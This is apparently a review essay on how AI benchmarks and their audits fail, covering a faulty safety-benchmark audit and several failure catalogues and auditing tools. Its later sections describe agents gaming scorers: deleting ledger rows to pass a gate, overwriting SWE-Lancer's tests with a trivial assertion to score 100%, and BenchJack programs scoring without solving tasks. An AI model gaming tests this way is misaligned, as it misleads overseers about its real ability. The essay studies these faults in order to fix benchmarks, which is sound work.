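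Low spread is sometimes the right result. Suppose a regulator requires models to refuse 100 requests for help with making a nerve agent. Ideally, every model would score 100%, and it would be absurd to make the requests harder just to produce a ranking. Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation is welcome when a valid benchmark shows that models have mastered a task. Saturation is also common in safety benchmarks, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes substantial ceiling effects in them.

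But a test that no system can fail would give the same column of perfect scores. The scorer might count any reply as a refusal, much as FieldWorkArena's validator accepted any message, or the requests might be so crude that even a badly protected model refuses them. The people running the test can check by including a model they know to be unsafe, such as one with its safety training deliberately removed. The other models' perfect scores are evidence of safety if that model fails, but not if it passes.

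A model that complies with every request is easy to catch, so the test also needs a control closer to the limit. If responses are independent, a model that complies with 5% of such requests has a 0.6% chance of refusing all 100, so the regulator's test would nearly always catch it. A model that complies with 1% has a 37% chance of refusing all 100, so it would often pass.

Calibrating a safety test on safe models can make it worse. A filter like the one for MMGist would delete every request that all the reference models refuse, including any that an unsafe model would grant. Ai2 found that 10% of the questions in its benchmarks gave nearly the same results for the models as the full set. But it warns that someone could use the same estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model could pass. Before anyone drops a safety item for being too easy,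 the reference panel should include systems that ought to fail it.

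## An audit of five safety benchmarks: when the audit itself tests nothing

An auditor can check a safety benchmark by editing its items and comparing a model's scores before and after. Changing an item's layout should not affect the score, but changing what it tests usually should. Shao ran a test of this kind by shuffling the evidence. But the software that makes the edits and compares the scores can also be faulty, and the auditor may then report a reassuring number without having tested the benchmark.

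In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe how they audited five safety benchmarks and found a series of faults in their own code. They think such faults matter for regulation because the EU's AI Act, NIST's voluntary risk framework and a Chinese national standard all call for documented evidence from evaluations.

### Three kinds of edit and one ratio

Li and colleagues tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each of the five benchmarks. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on common falsehoods, and BBQ (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests them for stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe, with one sentence more stereotyping than the other. ToxiGen (2022) contains machine-written toxic and harmless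 statements about 13 minority groups. XSTest (2023) tests whether models refuse safe requests, such as how to blow up a balloon, because they resemble dangerous ones.

The team made nine edits to each item. Three changed the format, such as capitalization, spacing or option order. Three changed the wording but kept the meaning. The other three changed the attribute under test. These edits reversed the question in TruthfulQA, swapped the social groups in BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, turned toxic statements into harmless ones or the reverse in ToxiGen, and exchanged safe and unsafe requests in XSTest.

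For each kind of edit, the team averaged the absolute difference between the edited and original scores. They then calculated

ratio = attribute change / max(format change, wording change, 0.01)

A ratio above 1 means that scores changed more with the attribute than with the question's format or wording. On TruthfulQA, Mistral's attribute change was 1.000, its format change 0.120 and its wording change 0.105, so its ratio was 1.000 / 0.120, or 8.33.

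The 0.01 prevents division by zero, but a tiny denominator still inflates the ratio. Suppose the attribute change is 0.2 and the format and wording changes are both 0.1, which gives a ratio of 2. If a bug stops the format and wording edits from taking effect, those two changes fall to zero and the ratio rises to 20, which makes the benchmark look ten times as selective.

### Edits that never reached the scorer

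One format edit changed the style of the labels on the answer options. The team had updated the program that displayed the prompts, but the scorer built its own prompts in a separate file that ignored the change. Only 0.2% of the format edits to TruthfulQA and 1.8% of those to BBQ left the displayed prompt unchanged, but 100% of them left the scorer's prompt unchanged on both benchmarks. The team has since fixed the problem.

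CrowS-Pairs still has a related fault. Its scorer uses only the two sentences, but five of the six editing methods change a separate question field, so 83% of the edits have no effect on the score.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), an independent study, describes a similar bug. Code that loaded BBQ items into three commercial agent frameworks left out the answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown", which at first looked like a dramatic increase in bias. Gringras found the cause by reading the exact text the models had received.

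An edit can also reach the scorer without making the intended change. For *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), people checked machine-made edits to scientific claims and confirmed the intended change in only 57.8% of the edits to tense or modality. Li and colleagues planned a human check of their own but dropped it. They could then no longer show that their statistic measured sensitivity to the construct, so they renamed it from "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" to "Contrast Selectivity Ratio".

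### Answers the extractor could not read

In the original version of the audit, the models wrote free text and a search pattern extracted the answer. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the pattern found an answer in only 44% of responses, and the scorer counted the other 56% as wrong. If a format edit changed how Qwen phrased its answers, the share that the pattern could read changed, and so did the score, even if Qwen chose the same options. Li and colleagues now compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, so there is no text to interpret.

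Extraction faults can also create differences between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the extraction pattern failed on 66.3% of TruthfulQA responses from the smallest EuroLLM model but on none from the two larger ones. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) attributes a 76-point accuracy gap on security logs to the extractor. Gringras's extractor looked for a single capital letter and mistook the pronoun "I" in replies such as "I can determine that" for an answer. Fixing this error shrank the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15.

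### Scores that meant something else

The loading code for CrowS-Pairs had marked the more stereotyping sentence in each pair as the correct answer. Mistral's original accuracy of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness, but it meant the model had chosen the stereotype almost every time. Nangia and colleagues' ideal score is 50%, which means no preference.

Li and colleagues may overstate the result when they call the 0.99 maximal stereotyping, because Mistral scored 0.67 under the repaired scorer, which compares the probability the model assigns to each sentence. The stereotyping sentence also seems to have been the first option in every pair, so a tendency to pick the first option could explain much of the 0.99. The 0.67 is open to doubt too, because Nangia and colleagues designed their score for models that fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides, and knew of no reliable way to calculate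 it for models that, like Mistral, write from left to right.

Option order affected TruthfulQA scores. In the version with several correct options per question, the loading code always listed the correct ones first, and Qwen scored a perfect 1.000 in an early run. The team switched to the version with one correct option and shuffled the order. TruthfulQA's makers also warned that their multiple-choice versions could inflate scores, and released a replacement in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025).

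The ToxiGen fault arose during a repair. The new scorer was meant to compare the probabilities of two possible next words, one for toxic and one for non-toxic. But it requested only the 50 most probable words, and on most items neither word was among them. The scorer then treated both probabilities as zero and defaulted to the more common class. Format and wording edits couldn't affect that default, so the measured change for both was exactly zero. The measured change for attribute edits was 0.2, but only because those edits had changed some of the answer keys. The formula would give a ratio of 20. Li and colleagues caught the fault by looking at the probabilities for individual items, and now request the two words directly.

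Defaults have misled other developers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that accidentally deleted the scoring rules from a judging model's prompt while trying to improve it. The harness could no longer read the judge's output, so it filled in a default of 3 for every score. Because 3 was closer to the human ratings than the old judge's 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt. *Position* (2026), which draws lessons from building another harness, reports that a mismatch between two of that harness's programs caused every failed script to be recorded as a success.

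### Resampling that separated the pairs

The team's confidence intervals had a fault as well. They come from the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws random samples of the items and recalculates the result. The original code drew the original scores and the edited scores from different items. For a simple difference between two scores,

variance of the difference = variance of edited score + variance of original score − 2 × covariance

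Drawing the two separately loses the covariance between them, so the interval becomes too wide if a model tends to get the same items right before and after an edit, and too narrow if the edit tends to reverse its scores.

The evidence for this fault is weaker than for the others. It is one ToxiGen result from a Llama model that the team later dropped, with a ratio of about 9.5 and an interval 26.4 wide. Li and colleagues did not run both methods on the same data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

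### What no change means on BBQ

In one BBQ item, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organised a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown", and swapping the ages doesn't change that. A fair model should therefore have an attribute change of zero on such items, and a ratio of zero. But on TruthfulQA, the opposite question should get a different answer, so no change would be a bad sign. Li and colleagues call BBQ an invariance benchmark and TruthfulQA a diagnostic one, and argue that nobody can interpret the ratio without knowing which type it came from.

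Qwen's attribute change on BBQ was exactly zero, which could mean that Qwen is perfectly fair, that the test is broken, or that Qwen can't do the task. Its accuracy of 34.0% suggests the third explanation is possible, because guessing among three options would give 33.3%. A program that always picked the same option could also have an attribute change of zero. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) use the term "vacuous neutrality" for models that look unbiased because they are incompetent. Their examples are smaller Qwen models that showed almost no bias on BBQ but scored only about 16% on a measure of accuracy for questions whose text left the answer open.

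The low accuracy may also come partly from the scorer. In *SafetyRepro* (2026), the same three researchers ran this Qwen model through three standard evaluation packages, and its BBQ scores differed by up to 22.7 points. The packages had the same nominal settings but scored different things, such as the probability of an answer's letter or of its full text.

### What a large change means

A large attribute change is also hard to interpret, because the ratio uses changes in score, not changes in the model's answer. A program that complies with every XSTest request is right on the safe requests and wrong on the unsafe ones. If the edit swaps each request for its opposite and updates the expected response to match, every score changes even though the program still complies every time. Changes to format and wording don't affect its scores, so its ratio is 1 / 0.01 = 100, the highest possible.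 A model that handled every request correctly before and after the swap would have a ratio of zero.

Mistral's XSTest results resemble the program's. Its attribute change was 0.990, its format change 0.012 and its ratio 84.86. Either Mistral complied with nearly everything, or the ten search patterns for detecting refusals missed most of its refusals.

The TruthfulQA results are also suspicious, because the attribute change was exactly 1.000 for both models. Qwen originally got 97 of the 200 questions right, so a change of 1.000 means that under each of the three edits, all 97 right answers became wrong and all 103 wrong answers became right. No ordinary model would do this by understanding the new questions, but it would happen if the code reversed the answer key and the model's answers stayed the same. The original code did reverse the key. Li and colleagues report that they replaced this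 step with a rewritten question, but some form of the reversal seems to have survived, though only the models' individual answers could confirm it.

### Six checks and ten results

Li and colleagues propose a gate of six checks that an audit result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed:

| Check | Requirement | State in this audit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits reach the scorer | Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scorer's input unchanged, and any extractor reads at least 95% of responses | Partly implemented |
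| Score above baseline | The original score beats guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by two standard errors | Implemented |
| Usable denominator | The format or wording change is at least 0.02 | Implemented |
| Paired uncertainty | Resampling keeps each item's original and edited scores together | Implemented |
| Benchmark type | The report states whether the attribute edit should change the answer | Proposed |
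| Tested repairs | Each scoring repair comes with an inspection of the scorer's output and a test that fails on the old bug | Proposed |

The team then gave each model-benchmark pair one status:

| Model | Benchmark | Original score | Format change | Wording change | Attribute change | Ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | CrowS-Pairs | 0.655 | 0.095 | 0.000 | 0.135 | 1.42 | Ineligible |
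| Mistral | CrowS-Pairs | 0.670 | 0.095 | 0.000 | 0.133 | 1.40 | Ineligible |
| Mistral | BBQ | 0.425 | 0.113 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.34 | Ineligible |
| Qwen | XSTest | 0.620 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.817 | 5.83 | Scorer unvalidated |
| Qwen | ToxiGen | 0.785 | 0.058 | 0.087 | 0.708 | 8.17 | Scorer unvalidated |
| Mistral | ToxiGen | 0.765 | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.692 | 11.22 | Scorer unvalidated |
| Qwen | BBQ | 0.340 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 | Failed |
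| Mistral | XSTest | 0.565 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.990 | 84.86 | Failed |
| Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.485 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 13.04 | Exploratory |
| Mistral | TruthfulQA | 0.520 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 1.000 | 8.33 | Exploratory |

The CrowS-Pairs results are ineligible because most edits fall outside what the scorer measures. Mistral's BBQ result is ineligible because the ratio doesn't suit that type of benchmark. Nobody has checked the ToxiGen and XSTest scorers against human judgements.

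None of the ten results could have been confirmatory, because the team has not yet implemented the last two checks. The lack of confirmatory results is therefore not evidence about the quality of the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten pairs changed verdict between the original and repaired code, which is more informative.

The baseline check was useful. Qwen's BBQ score failed it, at only 0.7 points above chance when the check requires about 6.7. Mistral's XSTest score narrowly failed too, so its ratio, the highest in the table, did not count as a success. The denominator check is cruder because an ideal model, which would ignore changes of format and wording, would fail it just as a broken edit does.

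The two TruthfulQA pairs passed every implemented check and would become confirmatory if they also passed the two checks not yet implemented. If the answer key is reversed, the gate's best results come from an artefact. An honest inspection of the scorer's output should catch the reversal, which is a good reason to implement that check before relying on the gate.

### Publishing the errors

Li and colleagues want anyone who submits an audit as evidence to publish a log of the errors found during the audit. Each entry would give the error's type, when and how someone found it, which results it affected and what a reader would have seen. It would also say whether the error came from the original code or from a repair, how the team fixed it and tested the fix, how much the main result changed, and whether any of the problem remains.

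Such a log would have shown readers of the CrowS-Pairs result that 0.99 had once been mistaken for a sign of fairness. It would also show whether the auditors had looked at raw outputs. Gringras's analyses of the data under many alternative assumptions did not expose the "I" error, but comparing the outputs side by side did.

The team writes that a log entry is auditable only if it gives the misleading number and the size of the correction, but the log in their own paper condenses these details and leaves the full version to a later data release. More importantly, a log contains only the errors that someone found, so a careless auditor could publish a short log and appear more reliable than a careful auditor with a long one.

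The list of failures is also limited to faults that Li and colleagues had encountered, that were invisible in the reported numbers, and that a specific check could address. Other groups have compiled different lists. The study used two models, one prompt template and, for the main results, a single random seed, so it shows that these faults can happen but not how often they do. The team discovered two of the faults after registering its analysis plan and labels the later analyses exploratory.

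An auditor can find out what an audit misses by planting a known effect and checking whether the audit detects it. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, tested audits that look for memorised questions by comparing a model's accuracy on the published wording and on a paraphrase. They planted the effect by training four models on 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording, but also by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. The audit could detect only the difference of about 6 points, so it missed roughly 76% of the effect (interval 50% to 113%). Opoku and Banahene had also audited five public models and found no sign of an advantage on the published wording. Without the planted test, a reader might have taken that result as good evidence that those models had not memorised the questions.

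## How catalogues of benchmark failures are built

Li and colleagues based their six checks on faults found in a single audit. Other groups have compiled broader catalogues for auditors to apply to many benchmarks. These catalogues differ in their source material and in what they count as one entry, and both choices affect which faults an auditor will find.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues, who ran the null agent on τ-bench, drew their Agentic Benchmark Checklist from published reports of faults, good practice in software testing, their own experience building benchmarks, and a study of 17 agent benchmarks. For the study, they chose benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won conference awards.

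The checklist is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. When both hold, a pass shows that the agent has the ability.

KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics processors, failed on outcome validity. Its scorer ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory, so it passed programs that fail on other inputs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, which lowered a leading agent's score by 28 points.

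The rest of the checklist covers reporting, such as whether a benchmark's makers disclose its weaknesses. An assessor gives one point for every item a benchmark satisfies. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity, and none satisfied every reporting item. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, averages the three parts into an overall score. This score is a poor guide to which benchmark's results to trust. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark with full marks for both kinds of validity, gets 89.7, while MLE-bench, a machine learning benchmark that lost marks on task validity, gets 94.1 because its reporting is better.

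The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. For one type of attack, the scorer checked only whether a certain command appeared in the database log, not whether the database had executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In trial runs, the team also found a shortcut that let agents keep passing one kind of task, and closing it lowered success rates by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist cut the overestimate by 33 points in all, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. But Zhu had led the work on CVE-Bench, and someone less familiar with the benchmark might have found fewer faults.

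### BenchJack's eight classes

Wang and colleagues at Berkeley started from incidents in which agents had earned scores without doing the task. They traced each incident to its cause and grouped the causes into eight classes:

- The agent and the scorer share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The scorer runs code that the agent supplies.
- A judging model can mistake text in a response for instructions.
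- The scorer matches text too loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The scorer trusts results that the agent can alter.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

The team turned these classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover the benchmark's design, and the seventh covers attempts by its makers to cheat on it before release. BenchJack, the automated version, reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. That total is hard to interpret because most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. One failure to separate the agent from the scorer, for example, can do more damage than dozens of faults in individual tasks.

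BenchJack tests its findings by building a program that tries to score without solving any tasks. The program succeeded on more than 90% of the tasks in nine of the ten benchmarks. A working demonstration is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, but it confirms only those of the 219 flaws that the program used.

After one round of patches, the original exploit programs almost stopped working, but BenchJack searched again and found new ways to score on most of the benchmarks. The share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four. Three rounds of patching brought that share below 10% on those four. The others had design faults that a small patch could not remove, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

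All eight classes describe ways to pass a benchmark without deserving to. None covers a wrong answer key or a test that rejects good work, so a benchmark could be free of all eight and still have the faults of Humanity's Last Exam.

### Fifteen failure modes in cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, inspected eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions and ran ten models on them. They describe a score as the output of five stages: building the dataset, writing the prompt, running the model, extracting and scoring its answers, and combining the results. A failure mode is a recurring feature of any stage that can change the score even if the model's ability stays the same.

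SecEval, for example, limited responses to five tokens (short pieces of text). The service that hosts GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request. The scorer then searched the error messages for answer letters and found a few that happened to match the key, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

One task in CTI-Bench leaves unreadable responses out of the score calculation. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were right, so it scored 100%. It would have scored 0.2% if all 1,000 questions had been counted.

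Berriche and colleagues could measure many of these effects by changing one setting and comparing the scores. If the setting affected only the scoring, they reused the saved responses, which ruled out random variation between runs. They found 15 failure modes and checked all eight benchmarks for each one. Of the resulting 120 pairs, 34 showed the failure. Because the catalogue also records the 86 pairs where they looked for the failure and didn't see it, it is more informative than one that lists only the faults someone happened to notice.

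### BenchRisk

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, adapted a process that NIST developed for information security. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and collected 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 precautions. Their catalogue, BenchRisk, is unusual in including mistakes by the reader, such as misunderstanding a chart of the scores.

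Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, which experts estimate, and

risk = severity × likelihood

The likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and falls with each precaution. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs, which the experts estimate lowers the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and BenchRisk credits AILuminate with the difference of 0.56. It adds up these reductions and converts them to scores out of 100 for correctness, consistency, coverage, clarity to users and longevity (how long the results stay trustworthy).

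Of the 26 benchmarks, 24 scored below 30 for longevity, mostly because their makers had published the data and developers could train models on it. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by contrast, gives credit for publishing data and code. Publication helps other researchers find faults but makes later scores less reliable.

A high BenchRisk score means that a benchmark's makers have adopted known precautions, not that anyone has checked whether the failures occur. McGregor and colleagues also plan to accept the makers' own statements without evidence. When five co-authors separately scored BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.53. AILuminate came first overall. At least one of its makers also worked on BenchRisk, and the team discloses this overlap.

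### Auto Benchmark Audit

People have to apply most of these catalogues by hand. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe a system that inspects tasks one at a time and needs only a benchmark's name and address to start. (This group is separate from the Berkeley team.)

Benchmarks store their tasks in very different ways, so a coding agent called the evidence collector first downloads the benchmark and writes a program to sort its contents into a standard record for each task. Each record has the instruction, the reference answer, and the locations of the tests, the reference solution and the software environment. The collector also notes where to find the scoring code.

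An auditing agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 then opens and compares these files. It looks for faults in the instruction, the environment and the evaluation, and has to cite a file as evidence for each finding. It also explains the consequences and suggests a repair.

To judge severity, the auditor imagines giving the instruction, but not the tests, to five experienced developers. If most would produce work that the tests accept, the score is 0. A task that is clear but very hard also scores 0. A score of 1 means a competent developer could close a gap with some effort, perhaps by reading reference documents. A score of 2, a major issue, means that even an expert could not work out what the tests require.

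One major issue was in a command-line task from Terminal-Bench 2. The agent has to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator and let other programs send it keystrokes. The test connects through a single file path that is not given in the instruction, so it fails many set-ups that would work.

The system audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at an average cost of about $0.60 per task. It reported a major issue in 25.7% of them and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2%.

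The safety figure is too high because two of the 22 "benchmarks" in that group, BenchRisk itself and a collection of benchmark descriptions called BenchmarkCards, don't test models. The team had intended to leave out projects about evaluation methods. The auditor found major issues in 26 of BenchRisk's 27 "tasks" and in 197 of the 200 it read from BenchmarkCards. Without these two projects, the safety rate would be about 39%, still among the highest, and the overall rate would be 25.2%.

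Human reviewers confirmed the exact problem in 73% of 56 sampled major findings. If that rate held everywhere and each task had one finding, about 19% of the tasks would have a major issue. But the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, and many tasks had several findings, so the 19% figure is only a rough correction.

The audit also misses faults. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 57 of the 500 tasks, 21 of them as major. OpenAI's engineers had already found at least 82 faulty tasks. Even if all 57 flagged tasks were among those 82, the audit would have missed 25 of them.

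### Recall and precision on Terminal-Bench 2

Two measures summarise how well an audit performs:

recall = known defects found / all known defects

precision = findings that match a known defect / all findings

An audit that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision, and one that reports only a single obvious defect has the reverse.

Measuring recall and precision requires a list of known defects. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed repairs to 22 tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues set aside four tasks where the repairs only fixed the reference solution or added computing resources, and counted 21 separate issues in the other 18. A version of the audit that also used records of agents' attempts identified 14 of these issues, so its recall was 67%. It made 24 findings in total, so its precision was 14/24, or 58.3%.

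The precision is a lower bound, because even a real problem counts as a wrong finding if the maintainers did not repair it. The audit also flagged 11 tasks outside the maintainers' repairs. People reviewed its 11 findings on the seven tasks it rated as major, and confirmed eight of them exactly. The recall may be too high, because it is measured on 21 issues that the maintainers had already noticed, and an audit may do worse on defects that nobody has noticed yet.

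The audit missed four issues completely and only partly recognised three others. In one of the four, files left in the environment let agents cheat. The five-developer test is poorly suited to such faults, because most developers would pass a task that reveals its answer. Under the rubric, the auditor should report tests that accept trivially wrong work, but the severity scale mainly covers unfairly hard tasks. The invented question about transport protocols would score 0 on that scale.

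### What recorded runs add

The team compared audits based only on the files with audits that also used records of agents' attempts, across eight benchmarks. The share of tasks rated as having a major issue was 8.5 percentage points higher on average with the records. A record can show that a website has changed or that a program failed without an error message, which may be impossible to tell from the files. But reading the files was better at exposing vague metadata and leaks in the tests. The file-only audits found a major issue in just over half of the tasks where the fuller audits found one.

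An auditor that knows which attempts failed might blame the benchmark for those failures. The team found that many of the extra flags were on tasks the agent had passed, so this can't explain all of them. Knowing the results could still have made the auditor more likely to flag tasks in general.

When the team removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if good agents had been failing broken tasks, but also if the auditor had wrongly flagged sound tasks that agents found hard.

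Removing the faulty tasks also changed the rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight. After the removal, the systems in fourth to fifteenth place were within 0.8 points of each other, a difference of at most four tasks, so a small change in score could move a system several places. The faulty tasks clearly affected the level of the scores, but there is only weak evidence that they hid the true order of the systems.

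### BenchGuard

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool, BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, scorer and environment in a single prompt and asks it to find contradictions between them. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis problems, the instruction names one heart recording file but the reference solution reads another. Each part looks reasonable alone, and several rounds of human review missed the mismatch.

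Tu and colleagues report that BenchGuard recovered most of the 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench, but they acknowledge that this is not an independent test of recall, because their own audits had found those defects. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test because experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks without using BenchGuard. Tu's team split those revisions into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of them. Five models together found 20, for a total of $14.38, but they produced 383 findings for people to sort through.

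Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran their system on the same tasks as BenchGuard, with the same model, Opus 4.6. Their system found 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues, and BenchGuard found 13. Including partial matches, both found 19. On ScienceAgentBench, both found 10 of the 12 defects. These differences are too small to show that either tool is better.

Recorded runs helped BenchGuard less consistently. On ScienceAgentBench, Opus 4.6 found 10 defects without the agents' programs and 11 with them. On BIXBench, where only summaries of the runs were available, some models did better with them and others did worse, and the five models together found one more issue.

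### Overlaps, false alarms and unknown coverage

The six catalogues rest on different material and different kinds of evidence:

| Catalogue | Starting material | One entry is | Categories | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Literature, experience, 17 benchmarks | An item a benchmark satisfies or fails | Task validity, outcome validity, reporting | Experiments on faults, repair of CVE-Bench |
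| BenchJack | Past incidents | A flaw in a benchmark | 8 classes | Programs that score without doing the tasks |
| Berriche and colleagues | 8 cybersecurity benchmarks | A failure mode in a benchmark | 15 modes in 5 stages | Scores after changing a setting |
| BenchRisk | Documentation of 26 benchmarks | A possible failure | 57 modes in 5 dimensions | Expert estimates, agreement between raters |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Files from 168 benchmarks | An issue in a task | Instruction, environment, evaluation | Maintainers' repairs, human review |
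| BenchGuard | 2 scientific benchmarks | A defect in a task | 4 categories, 14 subcategories | Authors' confirmation, expert revisions |

Counts from different catalogues are not comparable, and even within one catalogue the categories overlap. Zhu and colleagues use the null agent's passes on τ-bench to illustrate a failure of task validity, but they record the fault under outcome validity, so τ-bench still gets full marks for task validity, though either label is defensible. In the cybersecurity study, Gemma-4's two readable answers appear under both scoring and aggregation, so the 34 occurrences are not 34 separate faults.

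BenchGuard sensibly counts findings by the repairs they need. Two findings count as one if a single repair would remove both, and one finding counts as two if someone could repair half of it and leave the other half.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Berriche and colleagues looked for wrong answer keys by flagging questions where most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these questions, confirming an error in only 23.8% and judging 65.4% to be false alarms. Yue and Vance's stricter rule, which required a unanimous answer, worked far better on MMLU. BenchGuard's unmatched findings on BIXBench also had to be sorted. Of the 272 findings, the team considered 24 to be strong possible faults, which reduced to five distinct problems. The sorting took less than an hour.

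Nobody knows how many kinds of failure the catalogues leave out. Wang and colleagues at Berkeley checked that their eight classes covered every incident they had reviewed, but they had derived the classes from those incidents. McGregor and colleagues ran a fairer test by scoring three benchmarks without adding to their list. They found failure modes the list did not cover, such as badly calibrated simulators, and declared those failures out of scope.

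In the cybersecurity study, five of the 15 failure modes occurred in only one benchmark. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, says that the chance of the next observation being of a new kind is roughly the share of observations whose kind has been seen only once. Here that is 5 out of 34 observations, or about 15%. The estimate covers only failures that the same researchers would recognise. They did not study whether the benchmarks measure the intended ability, so such faults could be common and never appear in their count.

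Assessors can also miss a fault that the catalogue covers. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes a check that agents are isolated from the answers, but SWE-bench Verified received full marks for task validity while its repositories still contained the later fixes in their version history, where an assessor had to know to look.

The lists used to test the automated tools also have gaps. Of the 24 expert-identified issues in BIXBench, 21 were unclear instructions and three were errors in the reference solution. None was a fault in the scorer, because the experts had revised only the questions and answers. BenchGuard's recall of 83% therefore does not show whether it would detect a scorer that passes an empty response. Testing that would require benchmarks with known scorer faults, which researchers could plant, much as Opoku and Banahene planted memorised questions.

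## What the cases share and why structural audits miss them

The catalogues list dozens of ways a benchmark can fail, but the failures described so far have a common cause. Structural checks test only the form of a benchmark's files, whereas validity depends on how scores change under different conditions. Scores should rise with ability, fall when a system loses the evidence it needs, and stay near zero when it makes no effort. The form of the files doesn't show whether scores behave this way, so a test with shuffled answer keys still passes, and adding more structural checks doesn't help.

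An auditor who reads the files for their meaning can do better, because they can predict from a task and its tests what a good agent would score. An actual run may still turn out differently.

### The vacuous pass

Some checks on content also fail, because they report success without examining anything, which is called a vacuous pass. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines it for software that lets an AI agent keep working until a separate check, called a gate, accepts the result. A gate is vacuous if the condition it tests is true when the agent's work is absent or empty. An agent can then pass on its first attempt by deleting the work.

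One of their own gates had this fault. The agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the gate tested whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions. A line-by-line review misses the fault because each condition is reasonable. Both apply only to the transactions that exist, and the gate doesn't require any to exist. Bhardwaj and his co-authors found 47 vacuous gates in their published catalogue, all in code that had passed review.

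A gate can also cause the empty result itself. Another gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of known law reports. If an invented case cited a report that wasn't on the list, the search found no citations, so the gate counted no invalid ones and passed the document. The ToxiGen scorer that looked for two words among the 50 most probable usually found neither, and failed in much the same way.

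The same problem occurs in access control, the rules that determine who may open or change which records. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, tested lists of requests that a system must always refuse. A clause in such a list is sound if the organisation's policy grants none of the requests it covers. Twelve clauses passed only because they covered no requests, so the researchers also check that each clause covers at least one.

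Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly recommend confirming that there is something to examine before examining it. Their repaired ledger gate checks for the original transactions by identifier, so it catches an agent that deletes only a few. Setting a minimum takes judgement, because one that is too high rejects good work.

This remedy doesn't help if the system being tested can supply the answer to the check, a fault that Bhardwaj and his co-authors call self-attestation. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password and score 100% by replacing the tests with a statement that 1 equals 1. A check that the tests are present and run would still pass, so the scorer needs a copy of the tests that the agent can't reach.

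Checks also tend to look better than they are when their makers test them on faults they already know. The repaired gates in *Bounded Loops* accepted none of 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work. When the team froze the gates and ruined the work in new ways, the gates accepted 23.3% of it.

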